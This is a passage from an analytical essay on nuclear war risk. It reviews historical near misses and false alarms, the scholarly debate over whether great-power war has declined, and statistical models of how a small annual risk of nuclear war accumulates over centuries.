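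The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, has pieced together what probably happened next. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, dazzled the officers with searchlights and fired cannon past them. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the conning tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back, and the order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

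The evidence for this is second-hand. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, gave a different version in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), in which Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still under water, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, in 1997. In that talk, published on a naval website as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says the captain could have dived by instinct and assumed he was at war, but was too dazzled to give any order. He mentions neither an order to use the nuclear torpedo nor his own part in stopping it. But he was also defending the navy's reputation, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no such order.

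Hellman thinks a 25 per cent chance that the submarine B-59 would have fired is reasonable, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. That seems high for an order that never left the conning tower, especially if Lewis and colleagues are right that a launch needed the consent of three senior officers. But if the submarine had dived with its officers convinced they were at war, their orders might have allowed them to fire.

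On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights had made it hard for the pilot to navigate by the stars. Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles. The two American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which their pilots could physically fire on their own. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote to Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

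### Later crises

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet leaders already feared that the West might disguise a first strike as an exercise, and their spies were watching for signs of a strike. Able Archer produced several, including new procedures for releasing weapons and a move to wartime headquarters. The KGB wrongly told its London station that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet air forces in eastern Europe raised their readiness while the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital on dialysis.

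As a precaution, the Americans dropped a plan to include President Reagan in the Able Archer exercise because they worried about how it would look in Moscow. A former chief historian of the CIA thinks that only warnings from Oleg Gordievsky, a British agent inside the KGB, stopped the situation from getting out of hand. But General Andrian Danilevich said that nobody at Soviet military headquarters, where he worked, believed an attack was imminent. Russia has released no documents on how the leadership reacted, so the evidence that war was close is weak. Able Archer is still good evidence of how badly each side could misread the other.

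India and Pakistan have had several crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1999, Pakistani soldiers and militants crossed the line that divides Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. According to Lewis and colleagues, Pakistan moved nuclear weapons out of storage during the fighting. President Clinton told the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, about these preparations and persuaded him to withdraw. Sharif later said he had not known about the preparations. After an attack on India's parliament in December 2001, the two countries kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months.

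The most recent fighting went further in some ways. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck targets inside Pakistan. Over the next four days both sides used aircraft, missiles and drones. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes this as the first large-scale air combat between nuclear-armed states, with the deepest strikes in fifty years. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one close to Pakistan's army headquarters. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said none was planned. The two sides stopped fighting the same day. The United States claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India said the two militaries had arranged it directly.

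Nuclear weapons did not deter either country from bombing the other in 2025, though fear of escalation may have helped end the fighting quickly. No public evidence shows that either government came close to using a nuclear weapon.

### False alarms and a stray missile

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Software for simulating an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

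Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident in a memo, which Odom passed up to President Carter (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that something was wrong. The display showed over 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up nothing, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers formally judged the attack false in less than six minutes, before anyone called the conference that would have included the president. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

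Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, remembered a narrower escape. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates these calls to November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues date them to June 1980.

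The June alarms came from faulty equipment. A small computer that passed data from NORAD to other command posts began putting random 2s where there should have been zeros. Brown's memo to Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives the sequence on 3 June:

- **At the start,** a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a small threat that quickly grew to 200 missiles.
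- **Within two minutes,** bomber crews were on their way to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **After twelve minutes,** the Pentagon's command centre also saw 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.
- **During the conference that followed,** Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. NORAD reported that there was no attack, because its satellites and radars had detected nothing.
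- **After about half an hour,** the conference and the bomber alert ended.

NORAD's main screen received its data by another route and never showed the false attack. Engineers installed a fix, but the fault returned on 6 June and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown had told Carter in November that the system was fundamentally sound, but he now wrote that the new alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system", and he worried that after enough false alarms someone might ignore a real one. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but engineers could not make it fail again in tests.

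The best-known Soviet alarm came on the night of 25 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at a satellite warning centre when the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The rules required him to pass the warning up at once, which would have left the leadership eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought five missiles were far too few for a first strike, and the system could not find their exhaust trails, so he reported a false alarm. He waited 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

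On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia by letter a month earlier, but the message apparently never reached the radar operators, who saw something much like a missile from an American submarine. Within minutes President Yeltsin had the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. He and the head of the armed forces followed the rocket's path by telephone until it was clearly going to land outside Russia. The alarm arose because the letter was not passed on, not because the radars malfunctioned.

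On 9 March 2022, India's air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. The missile, which carried no warhead, flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan did not retaliate. India took two days to admit the accident publicly and later dismissed three officers for breaking procedure. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, but during their conflict in May 2025 the same accident would have looked like part of an Indian attack.

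### Was it luck?

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, thought the United States got through it by "plain dumb luck", according to Nautilus. Lewis and colleagues argue more broadly that individuals prevented disaster several times by ignoring the rules, and that governments cannot count on having such people in the right place again. Benoît Pelopidas, one of those colleagues, also argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, because it stops governments from learning from past crises.

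Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, explains why people can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Nuclear warning systems are so complicated that some failures will combine in ways nobody planned for. If the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, officers might have reacted more strongly. But officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape, treated the outcome as proof that the safeguards worked, and were slow to look for faults in the design.

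Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, rejects the view that the world survived by luck. He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful. He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant" from nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

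Many details of the near misses support the view that a single error would not have started a war. In 1980, a computer error alone could not have done so. The satellites and radars would also have had to be wrong, officers at several posts would have had to miss the mistake, and the president would have had to order a launch. Petrov's superiors might also have concluded that the 1983 alarm was false. In November 1962, a British intelligence officer in Moscow received a coded telephone signal that meant a Soviet attack was imminent. He guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught the agent who knew the code, and told nobody in London. The agent's CIA contact did pass the signal on, but his superiors checked it before doing anything else. That routine check ended the CIA's alarm, so the outcome did not depend on having an unusually calm officer.

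The two sides disagree partly about what counts as luck. A trained officer's good judgement is a safeguard if most of his colleagues would have done the same, but luck if it depended on him happening to be on duty. A better test is whether a different person or a trivial change in events would have changed the outcome. The American false alarms would clearly have ended the same way. The Norwegian rocket incident probably would have too, since anyone who waited would have seen the rocket turn away from Russia. The outcome on B-59 would have changed, if the National Security Archive's reconstruction is right, because it depended on a blocked stairway and on who was standing on the tower.

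Kennedy's caution also had limits. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) finds it sobering that Kennedy started a confrontation he thought so likely to lead to war, even if he overestimated the risk. Tertrais is therefore convincing about technical incidents in calm periods, but much less so about the Cuban crisis, when neither government knew what weapons the other's forces had or how they might use them.

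### How a near miss should change an estimate

Learning about a near miss gives two pieces of information that pull in opposite directions. Dangerous events happen more often than people thought, but one more of them has ended safely. The annual risk from such events is:

*annual risk* = *near misses per year* × *chance that a near miss ends in war*

Suppose an analyst guesses that one near miss in ten ends in war, and gives that guess as much weight as ten real cases. Historians then find ten near misses in 80 years, all of which ended safely. The analyst now has one imagined war in twenty cases, so the estimated chance of war per near miss falls to 5 per cent. The table shows what happens if historians find more near misses. The numbers are only an illustration.

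| Near misses found in 80 years | Rate per year | Chance that one ends in war | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 1 in 20 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1 in 30 | 0.8% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1 in 50 | 1.0% |

Finding four times as many near misses raises the estimated annual risk by only about 60 per cent, so a long list of incidents is less frightening than it looks, though still not reassuring.

This calculation treats every near miss as equally dangerous, but Hellman suggests looking at each one more closely. He compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss, with heads for war and tails for peace. Every toss since 1955 has come up tails, which would suggest that the coin is heavily weighted towards tails if it had dropped flat each time. But in 1962 it teetered on its edge before falling, which suggests that heads is more likely than the simple count implies.

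How close an incident came to war depends on how many safeguards were left. An incident should raise our estimate of the risk if it shows that fewer safeguards stood between an error and war than people had believed, as the news about B-59 did, and lower it if it shows that the safeguards worked independently, as in June 1980, when radar and satellite data contradicted the faulty computer's warning. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. If so, a few severe crises matter far more than a long list of computer faults.

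### The wars nobody could remember

A large enough war would leave nobody to count it, a problem called an observer selection effect. The effect is strongest for wars that would cause human extinction, because anyone looking back will find that none has happened, however great the danger was.

The effect is much weaker if many people would survive. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 was either 60 per cent, in a dangerous world, or 10 per cent, in a safer one. The chance of peace was then 40 per cent in the dangerous world and 90 per cent in the safer one, so the peaceful record is evidence for the safer world by a factor of 2.25. If any war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to look back would see peace in either world, so the factor would fall to 1 and the record would not be evidence for either.

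If a war would have left 80 per cent of people alive, the share of living people who look back on peace is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 45 per cent, in the dangerous world and about 92 per cent in the safer one. The factor is 2.0, almost as large as before. If only 15 per cent survived, which is close to the worst famine estimate for a war between Russia and the United States, the factor would drop to 1.2. For a war that killed 10 million people, about one person in 800, the correction is negligible.

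Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction, because it treats a person looking back as a random draw from everyone who survived. Near misses are useful either way, since survivors can count the times a war almost began, even if the war would have left nobody to record it.

### Has the risk of accidents fallen?

There are good reasons to think the risk of accidental nuclear war has fallen. The world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and has about 12,000 now. After 1979 NORAD required staff to warn everyone concerned before connecting test computers to the live system, and after June 1980 it kept voice lines open between command posts so that officers could identify a false display quickly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, found that warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer set off alerts. No publicly known false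 alarm since 1995 has reached a head of state the way the Norwegian rocket did that year.

The recent record is probably incomplete, though. B-59's story stayed secret for more than thirty years. The public did not learn of one of the 1980 alarms, a six-second fault on 28 May, until 2012. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) revealed another alarm, from October 1979. A warning system had reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, and Odom wondered how to spend his last four or five minutes. If American alarms can stay secret for this long, the small number made public since 2000 is weak evidence that few occurred. There is hardly any public record for China and North Korea.

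Known mistakes involving nuclear weapons have also continued outside the warning systems. In 2007 an American bomber crossed the country carrying six nuclear cruise missiles, apparently without the crew's knowledge. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear weapons, collided in the Atlantic.

The risk of a technical false alarm starting a war between Russia and the United States in a calm period is probably lower than it was in 1980. It is less certain that the risk from accidents during crises has fallen. Bunn, drawing on Sagan's work, argues that accidents are more likely in a crisis and more likely to escalate. More states now have nuclear weapons, conventional missiles can threaten nuclear command posts, and Washington has little dialogue with Moscow or Beijing about their arsenals. Hotlines help only if governments use them, and when Indian and Pakistani troops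 faced each other in 1987, the two governments activated theirs only after the American ambassador had stepped in.

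## Is war between great powers becoming rarer?

The worst near misses grew out of confrontations between governments, and both groups in the 2024 survey thought fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the chance of a nuclear catastrophe. The annual risk of nuclear war therefore depends heavily on how often great powers fight each other with conventional weapons. They have not done so on a large scale since the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, when American and Chinese armies fought each other.

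In 1986 the historian John Gaddis called the absence of all-out war between the superpowers since 1945 the "long peace", though other wars continued throughout. Researchers still disagree about whether the world has changed or has been lucky. Great-power wars are too rare to analyse on their own, so most of the evidence comes from wars between states of any kind.

### Richardson's two regularities

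The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and found two patterns. Clauset (2019) retested both with modern methods in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*.

The first pattern is that wars start at random but at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Every year has the same chance of a new war, however long it has been since the last one began. Ten years without a new war therefore don't make one overdue or show that war has become less likely.

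The second pattern concerns size. Deaths follow a power law, in which the chance of a larger war falls only slowly as the size increases. With the exponent that Clauset estimated for wars above about 7,000 battle deaths:

*chance of more than x deaths* ∝ *x*^(−0.53)

A war ten times as deadly is therefore still about 30 per cent as common. Clauset illustrates this pattern by imagining that human height followed it, with the average American still 1.7 metres tall. About 180 million Americans would stand 17 centimetres high, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out.

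The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly death tolls from 1946 to 2008 to find out how a few wars become so large. These wars grew by escalating, and did not usually start with intense fighting or last unusually long. In each further year of a war, the yearly toll had about a 10 per cent chance of doubling and a 1 per cent chance of rising tenfold or more.

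Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very deadly, but the team found no such tendency in wars between states, which can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and draw in allies. That finding rests on only 18 wars that lasted more than a year. To reproduce the sizes of older wars between states, the team had to use the escalation pattern of civil wars, then make the simulated wars start larger and escalate faster. The model shows that escalation could explain the largest wars, but it does not give reliable odds for a war between the United States and China.

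### A test on 95 wars

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, drawn from the Correlates of War, the database most researchers use. Each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, and a new one began every 1.91 years on average. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large wars. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003.

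To see whether chance alone could produce such a lull, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, so the simulated histories had no trend in the size of wars. Even so, 62 per cent contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. About 11 per cent contained a burst of large wars like that of 1914 to 1939.

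If the rate is constant, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. One of the 95 wars was that large, and about 52 wars start in a century, so the chance of at least one that large is 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42 per cent. The forecast therefore depends mostly on a single event, which makes its precision misleading.

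Clauset's estimate also comes to about 0.6 per cent a year, well above the 0.05 to 0.25 per cent that seemed reasonable for a nuclear war killing 10 million people. The two figures measure different things, because Clauset's model counts only battle deaths and does not account for nuclear weapons. But a war on that scale today would almost certainly involve nuclear powers. Anyone who accepts the lower range must believe either that such wars have become rarer or that most of them would stay conventional.

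The eighty years since the Second World War are too short a period to show whether great-power war has become rarer or the world has been lucky. On Clauset's figures, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens once every 161 years on average. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2026 was 60 per cent. If diplomacy and deterrence had halved the danger, the chance would have been 78 per cent, only 1.3 times as high. About 480 years would have to pass without such a war before the chance of avoiding one by luck fell below 5 per cent, the usual threshold for rejecting luck as an explanation.

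Smaller wars are more frequent, so they can reveal a change sooner. Clauset calculated that if large wars kept arriving at the slower rate seen after 1940, the slowdown would become statistically significant at the 5 per cent level about a century after 2003. If there were no large wars at all, it would become significant only a few decades earlier. He accepts that the causes of war may have changed since 1945, but thinks the record rules out a dramatic change.

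His test counts a quiet period anywhere in 181 years, though, which makes the recent one easier to attribute to chance. Someone with a reason to expect a change around 1945 could instead compare the years before and after 1940. At the earlier rate, about ten large wars should have started in the next 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5 per cent. That result is borderline, and it is biased towards finding a decline because the earlier rate includes the exceptionally violent years from 1914 to 1939.

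### The case for a real decline

The political scientist John Mueller argues that more and more people have come to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined. Critics accused him of mistaking luck for progress. He replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the heavy tail of war sizes.

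Several statisticians have since looked for a change without assuming a date. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a program that can divide the record at any point, but does so only if the periods on either side differ enough to justify the added complexity. After checking the method on artificial data with heavy tails, they applied it to the Correlates of War data and found clear breaks just before the First World War and just after the Second.

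Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used a different method and found that the most likely break came in 1950. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort added that the change might instead have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

We would also expect two breaks around the world wars if 1910 to 1950 was a uniquely violent period and the world then returned to normal. Nineteenth-century Europe had two long stretches without a great-power war. The second lasted until 1914, so an observer in 1913 could have made much the same case for lasting peace.

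*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, argues that the usual database makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For that period, the database includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. The paper instead uses Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and has no such rule. The table compares the number of wars that started after 1950 with the number expected if the 1800–1950 rate had continued.

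| Soldiers killed in action | Wars expected, 1951–2011 | Wars that started |
|---|---|---|
| All wars in the database (about 500 or more) | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

A shortfall as large as the first row's would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, and one as large as the second row's about 3 times in 100. Conventional wars as a whole have almost certainly become less frequent. The last row shows no decline, but it covers so few cases that it is weak evidence either way. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even among wars above the median size, their test would miss a real 30 per cent decline more than half the time.

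Some of the fall in deaths may come from better medicine, which saves wounded soldiers who would once have died. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist, argues that the decline of war is therefore partly an illusion. Spagat and colleagues reply that saved lives are a real improvement. Saving lives does reduce suffering, but better medicine doesn't make a war less likely to turn nuclear.

### The replies from the sceptics

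The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no long-term decline in *Only the Dead* (2019). Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, apart from jumps during the world wars, the rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He counts uses of force short of war as conflicts, which helps explain why his trend differs from Spagat and colleagues'.

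Escalation frightened Braumoeller because the chance that a small war becomes a huge one had not changed. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has a 2 per cent chance of becoming as deadly for soldiers as the First World War. Leaders escalate because they dislike losing, and each step seems reasonable at the time. He estimated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, each century has a 13 per cent chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1 per cent of humanity, or at least 70 million people.

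That is much lower than Clauset's 43 per cent, but it is for a war about four times as deadly. Clauset's power law gives a war that deadly roughly a 23 per cent chance per century, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear. Neither supports the idea that world wars are over.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. Over the past five hundred years, which have better records, large wars seem to have occurred at random, with no trend. They also argue that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, because the worst possible war has not happened yet. They estimate that the true average is at least 1.5 times the recorded one.

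Ancient death tolls are unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that the 13 million deaths attributed to China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century could be ten times too high, though their results held when they varied the figures. A bigger weakness is that they did not test for a break at any particular date, so their work provides little evidence about whether something changed in 1950.

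The two camps also disagree about whether to divide deaths by world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found little evidence of a decline in raw battle deaths but some evidence of one after adjusting for population. Clauset objects that the adjustment treats everyone on earth as contributing equally to every war, as if a larger population in Canada would mean more violence in Yemen. Dividing by population makes sense for measuring a person's risk of dying in battle, but it can't show whether great powers have become less likely to fight.

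### The return of war between states

Most of these studies stop in 2003 or 2011, and war between states has since become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year, recorded two conflicts between states in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025. The 2025 figure is the highest since its records begin in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths worldwide.

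OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists all eight:

- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis

No two great powers fought each other. But seven of the eight conflicts involved at least one nuclear-armed state, and the one between India and Pakistan involved two.

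Neither two bad years nor decades of quiet can settle whether war is slowly declining. Most of the eight conflicts were also far smaller than the wars in the historical studies, with Ukraine the exception. Spagat and colleagues acknowledged that by March 2023 the war there was almost surely among the deadliest quarter of conventional wars since 1800, but they still expected the next few decades to look more like 1951 to 2011 than the century and a half before 1951.

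### What might have kept the peace

If the decline is real, whether it continues depends on what caused it. The most obvious candidate is nuclear deterrence. If that is the cause, the great powers should go on avoiding direct war while each can retaliate, but states without nuclear weapons will have little protection. Russia's behaviour since 2022 fits this well. It invaded Ukraine but has avoided open war with NATO. But deterrence did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting in 2025.

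The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy argued that war has declined, using a chart in which the share of humanity killed in war drops after 1945. Scouras describes a reanalysis that found the chart fatally flawed. Nobody could reproduce it from its cited source, and it grouped the years into periods of unequal length, which distorted the comparison. Year by year, deaths since 1945 look similar to those in many earlier periods, and lulls usually follow major wars.

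Deterrence could explain a change around 1950, because the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, but the Korean War would explain it equally well. North Korea tried to conquer the South, and then American-led forces tried to conquer the North. Both attempts ended in disaster. Spagat and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, argue that the superpowers learned from this to keep their wars limited. A peace that depends on this lesson could weaken as leaders forget it.

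Trade should make war less attractive because both sides would lose business if they fought. If so, the risk of war between China and the United States will rise as they cut their economic ties. But trade did not stop Britain and Germany from fighting in 1914, and Clauset points out that globalisation can provoke nationalism, which makes war more likely.

Democracy may help explain why war between France and Germany is now hard to imagine. But democratic peace theory predicts peace only between democracies, so it is no reason to expect peace between the United States and either Russia or China unless their governments become democratic.

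The kind of norm against conquest that Mueller's argument implies could outlast any particular balance of weapons or trade. Russia's attempt to take Ukrainian territory by force is the clearest evidence that a great power can ignore such a norm. Its survival depends partly on whether other governments conclude that Russia gained more than it lost.

Braumoeller gives most weight to international orders, which are groups of states that accept common rules, such as the Western alliance after 1945. He finds that they keep peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely, and that none lasts. On this view, the coming century will be dangerous if the United States and China lead opposing blocs.

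Of these restraints, only deterrence still applies fully between all three great powers. The others are weakening or never covered those relationships. The present peace therefore depends more on nuclear weapons than the broad decline in conventional wars might suggest.

### Rarer but worse

Nuclear weapons may make great-power wars rarer but far deadlier. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight one war a century that killed 20 million people, an average of 200,000 deaths a year. Suppose that with nuclear weapons they would fight only once every five hundred years, but the war and the famine after it would kill a billion people. The annual risk of war would be four-fifths lower, but average deaths would be ten times higher, at 2 million a year.

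In this example, deterrence would have to make war fifty times rarer just to offset the greater harm a war would do, and eighty years without a great-power war are not enough to show that it has.

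## What does a small yearly risk add up to over centuries?

The chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people is probably 0.05 to 0.25 per cent a year, though 1 per cent is possible. These numbers are small, but states could keep nuclear weapons for centuries. The total risk over that time depends partly on today's rate, but more on whether that rate changes.

### If the rate never changes

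At a constant annual risk *h*, the chance of avoiding war for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, the formula that turned the survey forecasts into yearly rates. The chance of at least one war is the remainder:

*chance of at least one war in n years* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

| Annual risk | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | Even odds of a war after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 22% | 39% | 1,386 years |
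| 0.25% | 22% | 71% | 92% | 277 years |
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | 99.996% | 69 years |

Hellman applies the same formula to a child born today, who can expect to live about 85 years. If the risk of nuclear war is a third of a per cent a year, Hellman gets a 25 per cent chance of one in that lifetime. If it is 3 per cent a year, the chance is 92 per cent. The central range of 0.05 to 0.25 per cent a year gives a chance of 4 to 19 per cent.

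By the same formula, a 90 per cent chance of 500 years without a war requires an annual risk of about 0.02 per cent, or one in 4,750. The median expert's rate is twelve times as high, and the median superforecaster's is more than twice as high.

The risk of war is concentrated in crises, but this hardly changes the chance of war over centuries. Suppose one year in 50 brings a crisis with a 10 per cent chance of war, and the other 49 years carry a 0.05 per cent chance each. The average is 0.25 per cent a year, and the chance of a war within 500 years is 73 per cent, compared with 71 per cent at a steady rate. Hellman uses a constant rate because crises will come, but nobody knows when.

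### Nobody knows the rate

The table's long-run figures are too pessimistic because they are calculated as if the rate were known exactly. Suppose instead that the true rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45 per cent, which still averages 0.25. The world has a 78 per cent chance of 500 years without a war at the lower rate and a 10 per cent chance at the higher rate. The overall chance is therefore 44 per cent, compared with 29 per cent at a fixed rate of 0.25 per cent. Over a single century the difference is tiny, 79 per cent compared with 78.

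The improvement comes from learning. After 500 quiet years, people in this example would be 88 per cent sure that the lower rate was the true one, and their estimate of the annual risk would have dropped to about 0.1 per cent, though the danger itself would not have changed. Ord shows in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that this happens whenever a rate is constant but unknown, because each year of survival is evidence against the higher possible rates.

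*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* points out that compounding a yearly forecast as if it were the known bias of a coin leaves out this learning. With inputs its author considers realistic, the coin-flip method gives a 76 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century, while a model that includes the learning gives 57 per cent.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on a number *a*. For someone who began with no particular time scale in mind and has now seen 81 quiet years, from 1945 to 2026, the result is simple:

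*chance of t more quiet years* = (81 / (81 + *t*))^*a*

The formula averages e^(−λ*t*), the chance of *t* years without a war at a rate λ, over all possible values of λ. Each value has the weight λ^(*a*−1) e^(−81λ), where λ^(*a*−1) represents what the analyst believed beforehand and e^(−81λ) accounts for the 81 years without a war.

The parameter *a* works like a count of wars. The best estimate of today's annual risk is *a*/81, and a new war would add 1 to *a*. Setting *a* to 1 treats all rates as equally likely at the start and gives the same estimate as one war in 81 years. Lower values give more initial weight to rates close to zero. Setting *a* to 0.5 matches the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows nothing about the rate. Setting it to 0.2 reproduces the median expert's 0.25 per cent.

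| *a* | Estimated annual risk now | Chance of 100 more quiet years | Chance of 500 more | Chance of 500 more if the rate were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 45% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 67% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 85% | 67% | 29% |

If *a* is 1, the chance of a quiet century is 45 per cent with learning and 29 per cent at a fixed rate. Over 500 years, the estimate depends heavily on *a*, and 81 years of data are not enough to determine its value.

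The last row is probably too hopeful. Setting *a* to 0.2 means being about 40 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.01 per cent a year, or one war in 10,000 years. A quarter of the superforecasters gave answers that low in 2024, but the typical expert did not. If the same estimate of 0.25 per cent is held more firmly, as if after 400 quiet years with *a* at 1, the chance of another 500 quiet years is 44 per cent. For anyone who starts from the median expert's rate, the risk of a war over five centuries is therefore between a third and 71 per cent, and a little over half is a reasonable middle figure.

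The top row is a version of Gott's rule, which predicts how long something will last only from how long it has lasted so far. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* argues that there is little reason to use this rule when we have other evidence about the time scale. We have plenty of other evidence about nuclear war, including the near misses, and not all of it suggests that we are safe.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used near misses to estimate the risk of nuclear war. He first assumed that a typical incident during a crisis had a 10 per cent chance of convincing a government that it was under attack. He gave five times the weight to false alarms that left only minutes to react. He counted 100 units of this risk and one failure in the record, so he lowered the chance to 1.4 per cent per unit. After adding the danger of deliberate war in a crisis, he calculated a 44 per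 cent chance of nuclear war over the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3 per cent a year, even though he knew that none had happened.

The one failure was the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, which Lundgren counts because Petrov, the officer on duty, broke the rules by calling it false. Without that incident, Lundgren's estimate of the chance of accidental war during the Cold War drops from 35 to 15 per cent, so more than half of it depends on whether Petrov's decision counts as a failure.

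Ord also shows that the benefit of learning lasts only if the true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the annual risk cannot fall below 0.02 per cent while nuclear weapons exist. That minimum would hardly matter over a century, but over 10,000 years it would make the chance of war at least 86 per cent, however many peaceful years had come before.
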